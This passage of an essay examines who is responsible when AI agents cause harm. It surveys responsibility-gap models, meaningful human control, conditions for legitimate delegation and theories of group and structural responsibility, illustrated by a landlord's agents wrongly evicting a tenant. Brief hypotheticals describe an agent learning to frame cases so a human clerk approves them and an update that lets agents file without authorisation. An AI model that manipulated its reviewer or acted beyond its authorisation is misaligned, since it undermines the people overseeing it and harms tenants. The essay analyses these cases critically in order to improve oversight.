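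Naumov and Tao proved that when everyone acts in turn and can see the earlier moves, avoiding overlap requires an elected dictatorship, in which the agents' moves select one of them to decide alone. With only two agents, one must be in full control from the start. Neither has full control in the common arrangement where an AI agent proposes an action and a person can veto it. If a harmful action goes ahead, the AI agent could have prevented it by not proposing it, and the person could have vetoed it. The model therefore counts both as responsible, although it treats the AI agent as a decision maker and does not address whether software can deserve blame.

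The three checkers still leave a gap under majority rule if they vote in turn and all approve. The first can't stop the filing alone. After the first approves, the second can't stop it alone either, because a rejection would only leave the decision to the third. After two approvals, the third vote makes no difference.

### Responsibility for the lack of a responsible person

In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) look for someone who could have prevented the responsibility gap itself. They say that such a person has second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. If a conference reviewer fails to review an assigned paper, the reviewer is responsible. If nobody was assigned the paper, the chair of the programme committee has second-order responsibility. If the chair falls ill and nobody takes over, there may be a second-order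 gap, and the next step is to look for someone who could have prevented that gap.

In the checkers' case, the first and second checkers both have second-order responsibility. If either had voted no while the other voted yes, the third checker would have had the deciding vote and would have been responsible for any wrongful filing. The third checker has no responsibility at any level, because the first two votes had already decided the outcome.

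Jiang and Naumov proved that if each of *n* agents acts once, in a fixed order, someone is always responsible at the *n*th level or below. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most people would blame the first checker for approving a wrongful filing but would find it strange to blame that checker for failing to make the third one answerable. That kind of blame makes more sense for people who design a process. A landlord who never gave anyone the job of confirming debts is responsible for that omission, even if nobody further down could have caught the mistake.

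Checking a large system for such gaps is also hard. Twenty agents with one yes-or-no choice each have over a million possible combinations of choices, and Jiang and Naumov show that the problem belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method.

### The accountability horizon

The models above treat responsibility mostly as a yes-or-no matter. Tibebu and Shemtaga divide it into shares between 0 and 1, and propose four axioms that any legitimate way of assigning the shares should satisfy:

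- **Attributability:** only agents, human or artificial, that had a causal effect on the outcome can have a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** an agent's share can't be larger than the probability of the outcome, given what that agent did and knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one agent's share reaches some minimum, which they call τ.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1.

They prove that these axioms conflict when AI agents are autonomous enough and form a feedback loop with people. An AI agent's autonomy score is its executive autonomy (the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve) multiplied by its epistemic autonomy (how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's). In their hospital example, a diagnostic model scores 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 and a treatment recommender scores 0.25 × 0.70 = 0.175. The theorem uses the lowest score among the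 AI agents in the loop, written Λ, which here is 0.175.

The loop must include at least one person and one AI agent. In the hospital, the diagnostic model influences the treatment recommender, which influences a physician. The physician's updates then go back to the diagnostic model. Each participant's actions depend partly on how the others react to them, so the result is hard to foresee. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in such a loop can foresee its outcome with probability above 1 − Λ.

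Suppose a loop consists of one person and one AI agent, with Λ = 0.6. By the Foreseeability Bound, neither can have a share above 0.4, so together they can have at most 0.8. Completeness requires a total of 1. The missing 0.2 can't go to anyone outside the loop, because the theorem concerns outcomes that only the loop's members affected. In general, the axioms conflict when

Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|,

where |C_min| is the number of members in the smallest loop that includes both people and AI. This threshold is the "accountability horizon". It is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for a loop of two and 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 for a loop of four.

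Tibebu and Shemtaga say that above the threshold, an organisation must lower the agents' autonomy, blame people who did not cause or foresee the harm, or leave some responsibility unassigned. They say that more transparency or auditing can't remove this conflict at a given level of autonomy. This is partly a matter of definition, because if transparency helps a supervisor understand what an agent believes, the paper counts that as a reduction in the agent's epistemic autonomy.

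### Testing the axioms

The paper offers no evidence that any real system is above the horizon. Its hospital scores 0.175 and its trading firm 0.621, both below the threshold of 0.667 for a loop of three, and its government office has no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga produced a conflict by raising the trading agents' autonomy until the score reached 0.700, which left 10% of the responsibility unassigned. They also ran 3,000 simulated systems, but acknowledge that these test only the model's internal consistency.

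The proof uses Attributability, the Foreseeability Bound and Completeness, but not Non-Vacuity. Attributability is plausible, since it is hard to see how people could be responsible for an outcome they had no effect on. The Foreseeability Bound is much less plausible. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills them. The chance of death was one in six, so the axiom would limit the shooter's share of responsibility to about 17%. Most people would hold the shooter fully responsible, because taking that risk with a stranger's life was wrong.

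The revolver case also breaks Completeness, without any AI or feedback loop, because nobody else can take the other 83% of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim that a legitimate assignment always exists below the horizon, but their argument assumes that the foresight of everyone involved adds up to at least 1, which isn't true in this case.

Loop size also has an odd effect. With Λ = 0.6, a loop of two can account for only 0.8 of the responsibility, while a loop of three can account for up to 1.2 and so satisfies Completeness. Adding a third member who foresees no more than the first two would therefore make full accountability possible, even though nobody had become better at predicting or preventing the harm.

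To support Completeness, Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability, under which a court can hold each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole of a harm that it can't divide. But this doctrine counts against shares that add up to 1. Suppose the eviction costs the tenant $10,000 and a court holds both the landlord and the software supplier liable in this way. Each is liable for 100% of that sum. The tenant can collect all of it from either defendant, but no more than $10,000 in total.

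### If responsibility is not a fixed sum

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in 1985 that people don't become less responsible for an outcome just because more people are involved. If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either bullet would have been fatal, each is as responsible for the death as a lone killer would be. Philosophers disagree about cases where it took both bullets to kill. Some think each shooter is then less responsible, but that would be because each shot did less, not because someone else is also to blame. The first shooter would be just as responsible if the second bullet had come from a gun that fell off a shelf.

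The same applies to the three checkers under unanimity. If one of the approvals had come from a software fault instead of a careless colleague, the other two checkers would be exactly as responsible.

Some formal models keep the fixed sum. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each member makes over every order in which the group could form. By contrast, a measure that the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed in 2004 has no fixed total. It is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before one person's choice would have decided the outcome. For three checkers who all approve, the two methods give these results:

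| Method | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Shapley value | ⅓ each, total 1 | ⅓ each, total 1 |
| Chockler and Halpern | ½ each, total 1.5 | 1 each, total 3 |

The Shapley value is useful for dividing a bill, but it does not show that any single checker could have stopped the filing under unanimity, while none could have done so alone under majority rule.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, keep the fixed sum but assign the remainder to institutions, which might have closed the gap through standards, certification or monitoring. They also treat foreseeability as a yes-or-no condition, so the shooter with the revolver would not be less responsible because five chambers were empty. They calculate the institutions' share by subtraction, but say that institutions bear it when they had the power to act and failed to. If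 a regulator did everything it reasonably could, the subtraction may still leave a share of responsibility that nobody deserves.

Braham and van Hees use "completeness" for a weaker requirement, that every outcome has at least one person responsible for it. Replacing the fixed total with this requirement removes the contradiction in the theorem. A conflict with Non-Vacuity can remain, because nobody in the loop can have a share above 1 − Λ. If the minimum share τ is 0.5 and Λ is 0.6, nobody reaches the minimum, however large the loop is. But this conflict depends on the Foreseeability Bound, which the revolver case gives us good reason to reject.

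Without that axiom, the theorem still serves as a practical warning about feedback loops. Suppose the landlord's ranking agent learns which filings the clerk refuses and starts to present cases in ways that make the clerk more likely to approve them. The clerk's approvals then affect how the agent presents later cases, which affects the next approvals, and neither the clerk nor the landlord may be able to foresee the result. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that AI agents should not observe and adapt to reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. The landlord could follow this advice by having someone review any change to how the agent presents cases before the clerk sees the next batch. A landlord who knew about the loop and let it run could be fully responsible for the wrongful evictions that followed, and so could a supplier who designed the agent to win approvals.

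## When it is right to delegate and how much control to keep

The landlord made the most important decisions, whether to delegate the pursuit of arrears and how much control to keep, before any agent ran. We can judge those decisions using two frameworks. The first, meaningful human control, came out of the debate about autonomous weapons. The second, published in September 2026, sets out five conditions under which delegating work to an AI agent is legitimate.

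### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners and governments agreed that people should keep meaningful control over weapons, but they had no detailed account of what that meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offered one. It builds on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, according to which people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A powerful drug may stop someone from responding to reasons, and a brainwashed person acts through a process that isn't their own. The paper treats an AI system as part of the process through which people act, and turns both criteria into conditions the system must meet.

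The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have acted differently if either had been different. An image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails this condition. It usually gave the right answer, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them to account for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails here, even though an investigator could name everyone involved, because no single person meets both parts of the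 condition.

Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. A person may have meaningful control because they set good limits months earlier, whereas simply pressing a button whenever a light comes on gives them none. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) proposes that people working with drone swarms control the mission's purpose, its boundaries and any morally significant classification, but not each drone's movements.

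### Checking a chain of agents

In a system of many agents, tracking has to hold across the whole delegation chain. The treasurer's sub-agent responded well to its instruction, but it would have chosen the same 90-day deposit whether or not wages were due in 30 days. A tester can find such failures by changing one fact at the start of the chain and checking whether the final action changes. The landlord could run the agents on a copy of the records, add 20 invented tenants who had paid into the wrong account, and count the court filings against them. The landlord could also change a reason, such as by deciding to evict nobody over the winter, and see whether the agent that drafts the filings stops.

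No system would pass every such test, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must set a reasonable threshold for each use. Overall accuracy is a poor guide for setting that threshold, because the errors may repeatedly affect the same tenants.

Tracing responsibility depends partly on delegation records. It is easier if the organisation also assigns accountability to roles in advance, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests, so that nobody has to find a single decisive actor after a failure.

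A log can identify a person but can't show what that person understood, so somebody has to ask them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research that applied both conditions through interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features. The paper itself suggests asking what happens if the responsible person is unavailable. The landlord could ask the software supplier and the office manager, separately, who checks that the debts are real. If each names the other, the landlord knows that tracing has failed before the agents file anything.

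### Writing the reasons down first

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply both conditions to AI agents. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. The agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. But over a week, it mostly turns down students who want supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would object to that pattern but couldn't see it from any single refusal. Approving each email would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

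They propose that she write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda states the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should consider when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must hand a decision back. She then compares the steps the agent took with the agenda and revises the agenda. The landlord's agenda could state the purpose as collecting rent that tenants actually owe, forbid any filing until someone has searched for unmatched payments, and require the agent to send every disputed debt to a person.

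Baum and colleagues doubt that current agents can reliably follow such an agenda, partly because of the failures that Shapira and colleagues recorded. They conclude that organisations should postpone high-risk uses if agents can't do this. They also warn that written agendas and inspections can end up being done only for show. Their account doesn't yet cover agents that negotiate with each other, several people who share oversight, or principals that are institutions. It may fit a private landlord with three sub-agents, but would need more work to fit a housing company.

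### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons count as "relevant" under the tracking condition, as long as the reasons are human. In their view, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it and is culpable for the attack. Control is necessary for using a system well, but it doesn't make the use right. A landlord whose agents drove out every tenant who complained could also have meaningful human control over them.

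Veluwenkamp (2022) would close this loophole by distinguishing the reasons that move people from the facts that count for or against an action. Someone may carry an umbrella because they believe it will rain when it won't. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track the facts, because theories of responsibility are about the ability to act for good reasons. On this view, the tenant's payment counts against the eviction whatever the landlord wants.

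But the payment may be a reason for everyone to oppose the eviction, including the clerk and the supplier. In that case, knowing that the system tracks that reason doesn't help to identify who is responsible. Veluwenkamp thinks the most plausible solution is to determine responsibility by tracing alone. Baum and colleagues instead tie reasons to roles. On their approach, checking that a debt is real before suing over it is part of a landlord's role but not a passer-by's.

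Good reasons may also fail to settle a choice. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses choices such as whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist, where neither option need be better and yet the two aren't exactly equal. The landlord's agents might face such a choice if they could offer only one payment plan and had to pick between a tenant who had lost a job and one caring for a sick parent. Kozlovski also questions whether systems should respond only to good reasons, since it is unclear whether a driverless car should refuse to take a gambling addict to a casino.

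This vagueness does little harm in the case of the tenant who had paid, because any sensible list of relevant reasons would include the payment. It is a bigger problem for decisions about leniency. The landlord should either say beforehand what counts in those decisions or make them personally.

### When tracing leads to someone powerless

The formal definition of tracing requires understanding but not power. A junior engineer at the supplier may know that the agents can't see the bank records, and that tenants could rightly be angry about it, but have no authority to stop the product. She would still meet the definition as written. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven clearly want more than this, because they say tracing should provide people who are able and motivated to prevent harm. Kozlovski adds that picking someone arbitrarily isn't tracing, since the person needs suitable training and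 a system that lets them act.

It would be better to define the responsible person as someone who can see what is happening and stop it in time. If the named person can't do this, the organisation can move the responsibility to a role that can, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues instead that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon keeps control over what follows, because the commander could have left it off. This is persuasive when the person was free to choose and knew the risks. But in the landlord's office, the person who starts the agents each morning may be a temporary worker following a rota. We should therefore trace control back to the landlord's decision to put these agents into service on these terms.

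### Five conditions for legitimate delegation

In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu (2026) focuses on the relationship between the agent and its user rather than on the system. A manager who delegates hands over some discretion but can supervise its use and take it back. Mateescu argues that delegation to an AI agent is legitimate only if the user keeps comparable powers.

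| Condition | What the user must be able to do | How the landlord's system could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Choose what to delegate, and change or withdraw the permission | A software update turns on automatic court filing by default |
| Bounded scope | Rely on clear limits, such as spending caps or permitted types of decision | An agent meant to send reminders starts reporting tenants to credit agencies |
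| Intelligible oversight | Reconstruct what the agents did, on what authority and why | Nobody can work out why a tenant is on the list |
| Contestability | Interrupt, revise, refuse or reverse the agents' actions | The agents submit filings that nobody can withdraw |
| Preservation of practical capacities | Stay able to supervise and judge the work | After two years, nobody in the office can read a rent account |

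Accepting a platform's general terms doesn't count as authorisation. The limits on agents should depend on how well the user understands them, which suggests that a landlord who knows the agents well could safely give them more freedom. Oversight requires knowing what the model did and for what purpose, but not how it works internally.

The fifth condition concerns gradual change. Mateescu contrasts newer agents with Calendar.help, an earlier service that arranged meetings by email and whose users still saw and corrected much of the process. Agents that work in the background give people less practice. Mateescu cites a survey of 666 people that linked frequent use of AI tools with weaker critical thinking, but this link can't show which came first, and the survey didn't cover delegation to agents. The conditions are a conceptual proposal that Mateescu illustrates with existing products but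 doesn't test on users.

Mateescu doesn't rank the conditions, and they can conflict. A designer can limit scope by dividing a task among many sub-agents with narrow permissions, but the longer chain of delegation is harder to reconstruct. Asking people to confirm actions regularly keeps them involved, but asking too often turns approval into a formality.

Respecting authorisation conflicts more deeply with preserving people's capacities. Someone with a disability that makes official forms exhausting may want to delegate them permanently. Requiring that person to stay in practice would override the choice that authorisation protects. It seems reasonable to let people give up a skill when they alone bear the consequences, but to require them to keep it when others depend on their judgement. For example, the landlord's staff need to be able to read rent accounts as long as the landlord takes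 tenants to court on the basis of those accounts.

### The tenant's standing

All five conditions protect the user, not the tenant, who didn't authorise the agents and can't see their logs or interrupt them.

Requiring the tenant's consent would go too far. A landlord doesn't need a tenant's permission to go to court with the help of a human clerk, and if debtors could veto legal action, many debts would go unpaid. Agreeing to a clause about AI in the tenancy agreement would not be much better than accepting a platform's general terms, because someone who needs a home can hardly refuse it. Consent matters more if the agents use something that belongs to the tenant, such as private messages.

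The tenant has a stronger claim to standing, meaning a recognised right to challenge the decision and get an answer. Baum and colleagues argue that people have this right when the principal's role includes protecting their interests. The right doesn't lapse if the principal can't reconstruct what the agent did. They accept that, besides good logs, people affected by systems they never agreed to need institutions that recognise their claims and resources to pursue them. Their framework assumes both but doesn't provide them.

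An answer after an eviction would help the tenant little, so the tenant needs standing before the landlord files. The landlord could send a notice that lists the missing payments and names a person who can see the bank records and stop the case. That person would have to consider any proof of payment before the case went ahead. Some tenants would use this to delay, but a receipt takes only minutes to check, and a week's wait harms a landlord far less than a wrongful eviction harms a tenant.

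### Decisions to keep for people

Some people believe that a machine should never decide whether a person lives or dies, a position Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to the Holy See. Battaglia supports it by distinguishing a machine's autonomy, which is a capacity to operate, from a person's, which is a condition of being a moral agent. Greater accuracy would not answer this objection, because on this view whoever decides to kill should be able to understand what killing means. Some scholars therefore want a human to approve each attack shortly before it happens.

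Wood (2025) argues that if people set the targeting limits beforehand, even weapons that choose and attack targets without human input at the time can be permissible, and the lines of responsibility can be clear. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow for this possibility, but in 2018 they doubted that commanders understood such weapons well enough.

Refusing to delegate can also lead to deaths. Airliners carry systems that detect an imminent collision and coordinate an escape with the other aircraft, and pilots are normally expected to follow their instructions. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo plane collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people, after the jet's crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. In Matthias's example of rural cancer diagnosis, insisting on an expert could leave patients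 with no diagnosis.

Refusing to delegate can also be unfair. Busy human staff might look for missing payments only when a tenant complains, which favours confident tenants, while an agent could check for every tenant. The harms of refusing are easy to overlook because there is no record of the searches that were never made.

*The Interposition Problem*, a post on a European Commission forum that doesn't represent the Commission's position, proposes deciding what to delegate by asking whether the action can be undone, how serious its effects on the user are, whether it expresses something essential about who the user is, and whether a person has time to review it. The last question explains why pilots should follow a collision warning but a landlord should not leave evictions to an agent. Both decisions are grave and hard to undo, but the landlord has days to check. The third question suggests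 that a landlord who owes a tenant an apology should write it personally.

The second question needs changing, however, to cover the effects on everyone, not only the user. One eviction hardly affects a landlord with 2,000 tenancies, so it would count as minor if only the user's interests mattered.

The case for human control is strongest when a decision passes judgement on a particular person and somebody has time to make it properly. A landlord's decision to take a tenant to court is one example, though agents could still search the records and draft the papers. If people made more mistakes than the agents, the landlord could let human reviewers block filings but not add any, so that review could cause delays but not wrongful filings.

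### Two verdicts on the eviction

The landlord's system fails the tracking condition. The filing depended on the database entry, much as the wolf classifier depended on snow, and would have been the same whether or not the tenant had paid. Any other payment sent to the wrong account would have had the same result. The system probably meets the tracing condition, because the landlord could have found out which records the agents could see and could have known that tenants would expect an answer. Tracing doesn't lead to the clerk, who had no way to learn what the agents had missed. So the system was not under meaningful human control, and the landlord should explain why.

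The five conditions may lead to the opposite conclusion. The landlord chose to delegate, required approval before anything went to court, and could inspect the logs or stop the agents at any time. If the staff can still read a rent account, the delegation could count as legitimate even though a tenant who had paid faces eviction. The conclusion changes if we treat the clerk as the user, because the clerk didn't choose the arrangement, couldn't see why each tenant was on the list, and had 72 seconds to object.

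The frameworks can also disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose an update lets the agents file cases without the landlord's permission, but the agents now check every payment correctly, and the supplier's managers understand the system and accept responsibility for it. Tracking and tracing both hold, but nobody obtained the landlord's authorisation. Checking the five conditions would also reveal a gradual loss of skill among the landlord's staff while the agents were still working well.

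A landlord who knowingly used reliable agents to evict every tenant whose rent was a day late could satisfy all five conditions. The landlord would also have meaningful human control, unless tracking means responding to good reasons, as Veluwenkamp proposes. The tenants would then object to the policy itself, as they would if a human clerk carried it out.

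## Responsibility shared by groups, firms and networks

On most accounts, responsibility for a harm falls on a person who had enough knowledge and control to answer for it. If everyone involved in the tenant's eviction behaved reasonably, there may be no such person. Several philosophers argue that a company, a group or a whole network can still be responsible. Their reasons differ, so they disagree about who owes the tenant what.

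### Floridi's faultless responsibility

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, considers how people and machines can cause harm through interactions that are each morally neutral. He points out that if Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and the two together cause a disaster, it doesn't follow that they meant to cause it. An ethics that considers only intentional acts will therefore overlook such disasters. Floridi proposes starting from whoever or whatever was harmed and working back to the agents that caused the harm.

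The method adapts back propagation, which neural networks use to learn. When a network gives a wrong answer, back propagation works backwards from the error and adjusts the connections that produced it. Floridi treats a group of people and machines as a network of this kind and follows five steps:

1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network, by default, as equally and fully responsible, whatever it intended.
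4. Correct the outcome, for example through laws, incentives or social pressure.
5. Repeat until the result is acceptable.

An agent can escape default responsibility by showing it had no part in what happened. Everyone must know the rule in advance, and know that the others know it, because Floridi wants people to restrain themselves and each other before any harm occurs.

He illustrates the idea with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held three cyclists riding side by side all fully responsible, including the two who were there first, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. Another rule allowed up to three boats to moor side by side on a river. In a 1931 ruling on a case where a fourth boat had joined three others, the court held only the fourth responsible, because the others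 would have found it much harder to move.

These rulings fit a principle based on control better than they fit Floridi's. All four boats were needed to break the rule, as were all three cyclists, but they differed in how easily each could have corrected the situation. Floridi allows for this by suggesting that responsibility could be proportional to the ability to avoid the outcome. For instance, two cyclists chained together on their way to a locksmith could not separate when a third joined them. With this refinement, people who took part in a harm must still show why they should be excused, but they are no longer all fully responsible.

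Floridi also recognises that his rule puts more pressure on careful people than on careless ones. A cautious cyclist might never ride beside anyone, while a reckless one joins any pair on the road. Similarly, a careful software company might stop selling to landlords and leave the market to careless rivals. He proposes also holding reckless members individually responsible and designing incentives that reward reasonable risks.

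In the tenant's case, the landlord, the software supplier, the clerk and whoever misrecorded the transfer would all be responsible for the eviction by default. They would owe the tenant a correction and a change to the process that caused the mistake. The clerk could not see the bank records and should be excused, like the three boats already moored.

### Organisations as agents in their own right

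Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents distinct from their members. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List 2021) defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and can act on both. A company or a court can meet this definition, but the pedestrians on a street, as a group, do not. List's main argument is that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to believe that they are. A group's judgement can also differ from that of every member, as it did with the three checkers who voted on separate questions.

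List argues that an organisation must meet three conditions, besides being an agent, to be morally responsible. It must be able to make moral judgements and act on them, have the information it needs or reasonable access to it, and have control over its choices. A company with a working ethics committee might meet all three.

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that a group's responsibility cannot be reduced to that of its members. List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the individuals' legal responsibility fell far short of what the deaths seemed to call for. Holding the company itself responsible would have made up the shortfall, and managers, directors and those who designed its procedures would still have answered for their own parts.

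List thinks AI systems could one day be responsible in the same way, and describes companies as AI systems that run on people instead of electronics. But he recognises that what a company does depends on what its members do, while people may do no more than design an AI system and set it running. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes work only if the system, or a legal representative, is fit to be held responsible. Otherwise, companies could excuse themselves by saying that "the algorithm did it".

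*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring a moral AI system is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer responsibility can fill a gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. The second point seems right about blame. If a supplier contracts to answer for the landlord's agents, the tenant knows whom to approach, but the contract doesn't make the supplier culpable. List's proposal is more convincing as a way to ensure that somebody is answerable.

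Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, warn that the word "agentic", like "autonomous", can shift blame from companies to their models. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, questions whether group agents exist, and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with research on how individuals coordinate their intentions. List could reply that we still need group agents to explain what firms do, but that is not enough to justify blaming a firm. A better reason for blaming it is that it can change its procedures in response to criticism, even if it cannot feel guilty.

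If the landlord is a company, this theory may close the gap even when every employee behaved reasonably. The company had received the tenant's money and held a record of the transfer, so it arguably had reasonable access to the truth, even though no employee connected these facts. It would be responsible for the eviction and owe the tenant compensation, the return of the home if possible, and a better procedure. If the landlord is one person with a clerk, there may be no group agent to hold responsible.

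Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AI agents could also form group agents, much as people form corporations, with goals distinct from those of any member. At its 2025 Oxford event *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, the Institute for Ethics in AI considered whether AI systems could belong to groups alongside people. It should make little difference to the tenant whether the agents are members of the landlord's company or part of its equipment, because the company put them to work and should answer for the result in either case.

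### Complicity in a shared project

Group agency makes the organisation responsible, but the people inside it may say that they personally changed nothing. *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, an account of a talk by the philosopher, describes two common assumptions behind this excuse, that people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and that they are accountable only if they could control whether it happened. In a large group, every member may be able to say truthfully that they neither made a difference nor had control.

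In *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) rejects these assumptions for harms that people cause by acting together. He argues that people who intentionally take part in a joint project are accountable for what the group does, whether or not their own part affected the outcome. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference to the destruction, but he holds each crew accountable for the bombing because it joined in.

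This requires a way to decide who has joined a project. Kutz imagines two partners who plan to rob a bank. They recruit a driver who knows there will be a robbery but not that the target is a bank. They also buy a shotgun from a dealer who fails to check the buyer's police record. A guard dies in the robbery. The driver intended to take part in the crime, while the dealer carelessly made it easier. Kutz separately discusses people who help others do wrong without intending to promote it, and environmental harms caused by many people who never coordinated.

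Delegation to AI agents exposes a limit of this approach. A landlord who replaces a dozen rent collectors with agents has removed a dozen people who might have been complicit, or might have refused to take part. If AI systems are not moral agents, they cannot replace the rent collectors as accomplices, and the engineers at the software supplier may not share a project with the landlord in any meaningful sense. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, finds Kutz's principle an attractive starting point but argues that it needs expanding. A defender of Kutz could reply that having fewer accomplices does not reduce the landlord's own responsibility. That is true, but another theory is still needed to account for the supplier's part.

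Everyone in the landlord's office who knowingly took part in suing tenants without checking their debts would be accountable for the wrongful eviction. They would owe the tenant an apology and should stop taking part, even if a replacement would have approved the same filings. A clerk who reasonably believed that somebody had checked the debts did not knowingly take part. The supplier is more like the gun dealer, especially if it never asked how the landlord would catch mistakes.

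### Young's social connection model

Some injustices involve no shared project. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) that obligations of justice can arise from social processes that connect people, even people living under different governments. Her model concerns structural injustice, in which many people following accepted rules together produce unjust results. She argues that those who contribute share a responsibility to work together to change the process.

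Iris Marion Young's social connection model was partly a response to campaigns against sweatshops. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) explains that shoppers felt responsible for the conditions of distant garment workers, although they did nothing morally wrong by buying clothes. It describes their responsibility as political rather than moral or legal. McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, concludes that individuals should meet this responsibility by taking part in global civil society. Compensating the victim of one wrong and then withdrawing would not be enough, because the same process would keep producing victims.

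Young's last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, which she left unfinished, includes an example close to the tenant's situation. Sandy, a single mother, has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. She struggles to find another home she can afford within reach of her job, and when she finally finds a flat, she can't pay the large deposit. The people she deals with generally treat her decently and follow the usual rules, but she and her children face homelessness.

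*Young's Social Connection Model and Corporate Responsibility* argues that the model suits outsourcing, subcontracting and app-based platforms, where companies depend on each other but are neither fully separate nor part of one organisation. In such arrangements, it can be hard to identify a specific past action and a party to blame for it. A chain of AI agents supplied by several companies presents a similar problem.

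The main danger of Young's model is that wrongdoers could blame the structure to avoid responsibility for their own actions. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that the model plays down the culpability of the American people, who as a political collective voted to continue the Iraq war by re-electing George W. Bush. A landlord who had ignored complaints might likewise blame the housing system. Young answers that her model adds to ordinary blame without replacing it. An investigator should therefore look for culpable individuals as well as structural causes.

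In the tenant's case, landlords who use such agents, the companies that sell them and courts that accept filings in bulk would share responsibility for a system in which someone can lose their home because of a bookkeeping error. They would be obliged to work together on reforms, such as a rule that landlords must search for missing payments before they sue. The model does not determine who should compensate this tenant. Young also expects victims to help bring about change, which is a lot to ask of someone who has just been evicted.

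### Moral entanglement

In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that nobody may be to blame when an autonomous system harms a particular person, but argues that the people who made the system must take responsibility anyway. Making owners pay regardless of fault does not settle how we should judge them morally. A professional code can require engineers to answer for their systems, but it does not explain why they should have that duty.

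Goetze explains this with a familiar kind of case. At a family dinner, an angry child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but we expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents.

Goetze calls the parents' relationship to the child's behaviour moral entanglement. It arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another person's or thing's begins. The child acts independently, but the parents' past choices helped shape what the child does. Entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity. A strong entanglement creates an obligation to take responsibility, while a weak one gives only a reason to. This is why it usually seems worse for parents to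 refuse responsibility for their child than for citizens to refuse it for their country.

Engineers are entangled with an AI system because they choose its training data, set its goals and decide when its training is finished. Their intentions still shape its behavior, even if it learns things they did not foresee. Goetze thinks that when the system causes harm, they may owe an apology, compensation, an explanation and changes to prevent a repetition. They may also take some credit when it does good, as parents take pride in a well-behaved child.

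Identity is a doubtful measure of what someone owes. If two engineers made the same choices, the one who cares more about the work should not owe more to the person it harmed. Goetze also gives a reason that doesn't depend on identity, which is that engineers are often in the best position to anticipate harm and correct the system. But a junior engineer may have no authority to change the product and no money to compensate anyone. Goetze extends the duty to others who design, deploy or authorise a system, so the employer can make the changes and compensate the people harmed.

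The landlord who deployed the agents and the engineers who built them would therefore have to take responsibility for the eviction, even if they were not to blame. They would owe the tenant an apology, an explanation of how the false debt reached the court, and help getting the home back. The engineers should also give the filing agent access to the records that would have shown the payment.

### Human–AI co-agency and distributed virtue

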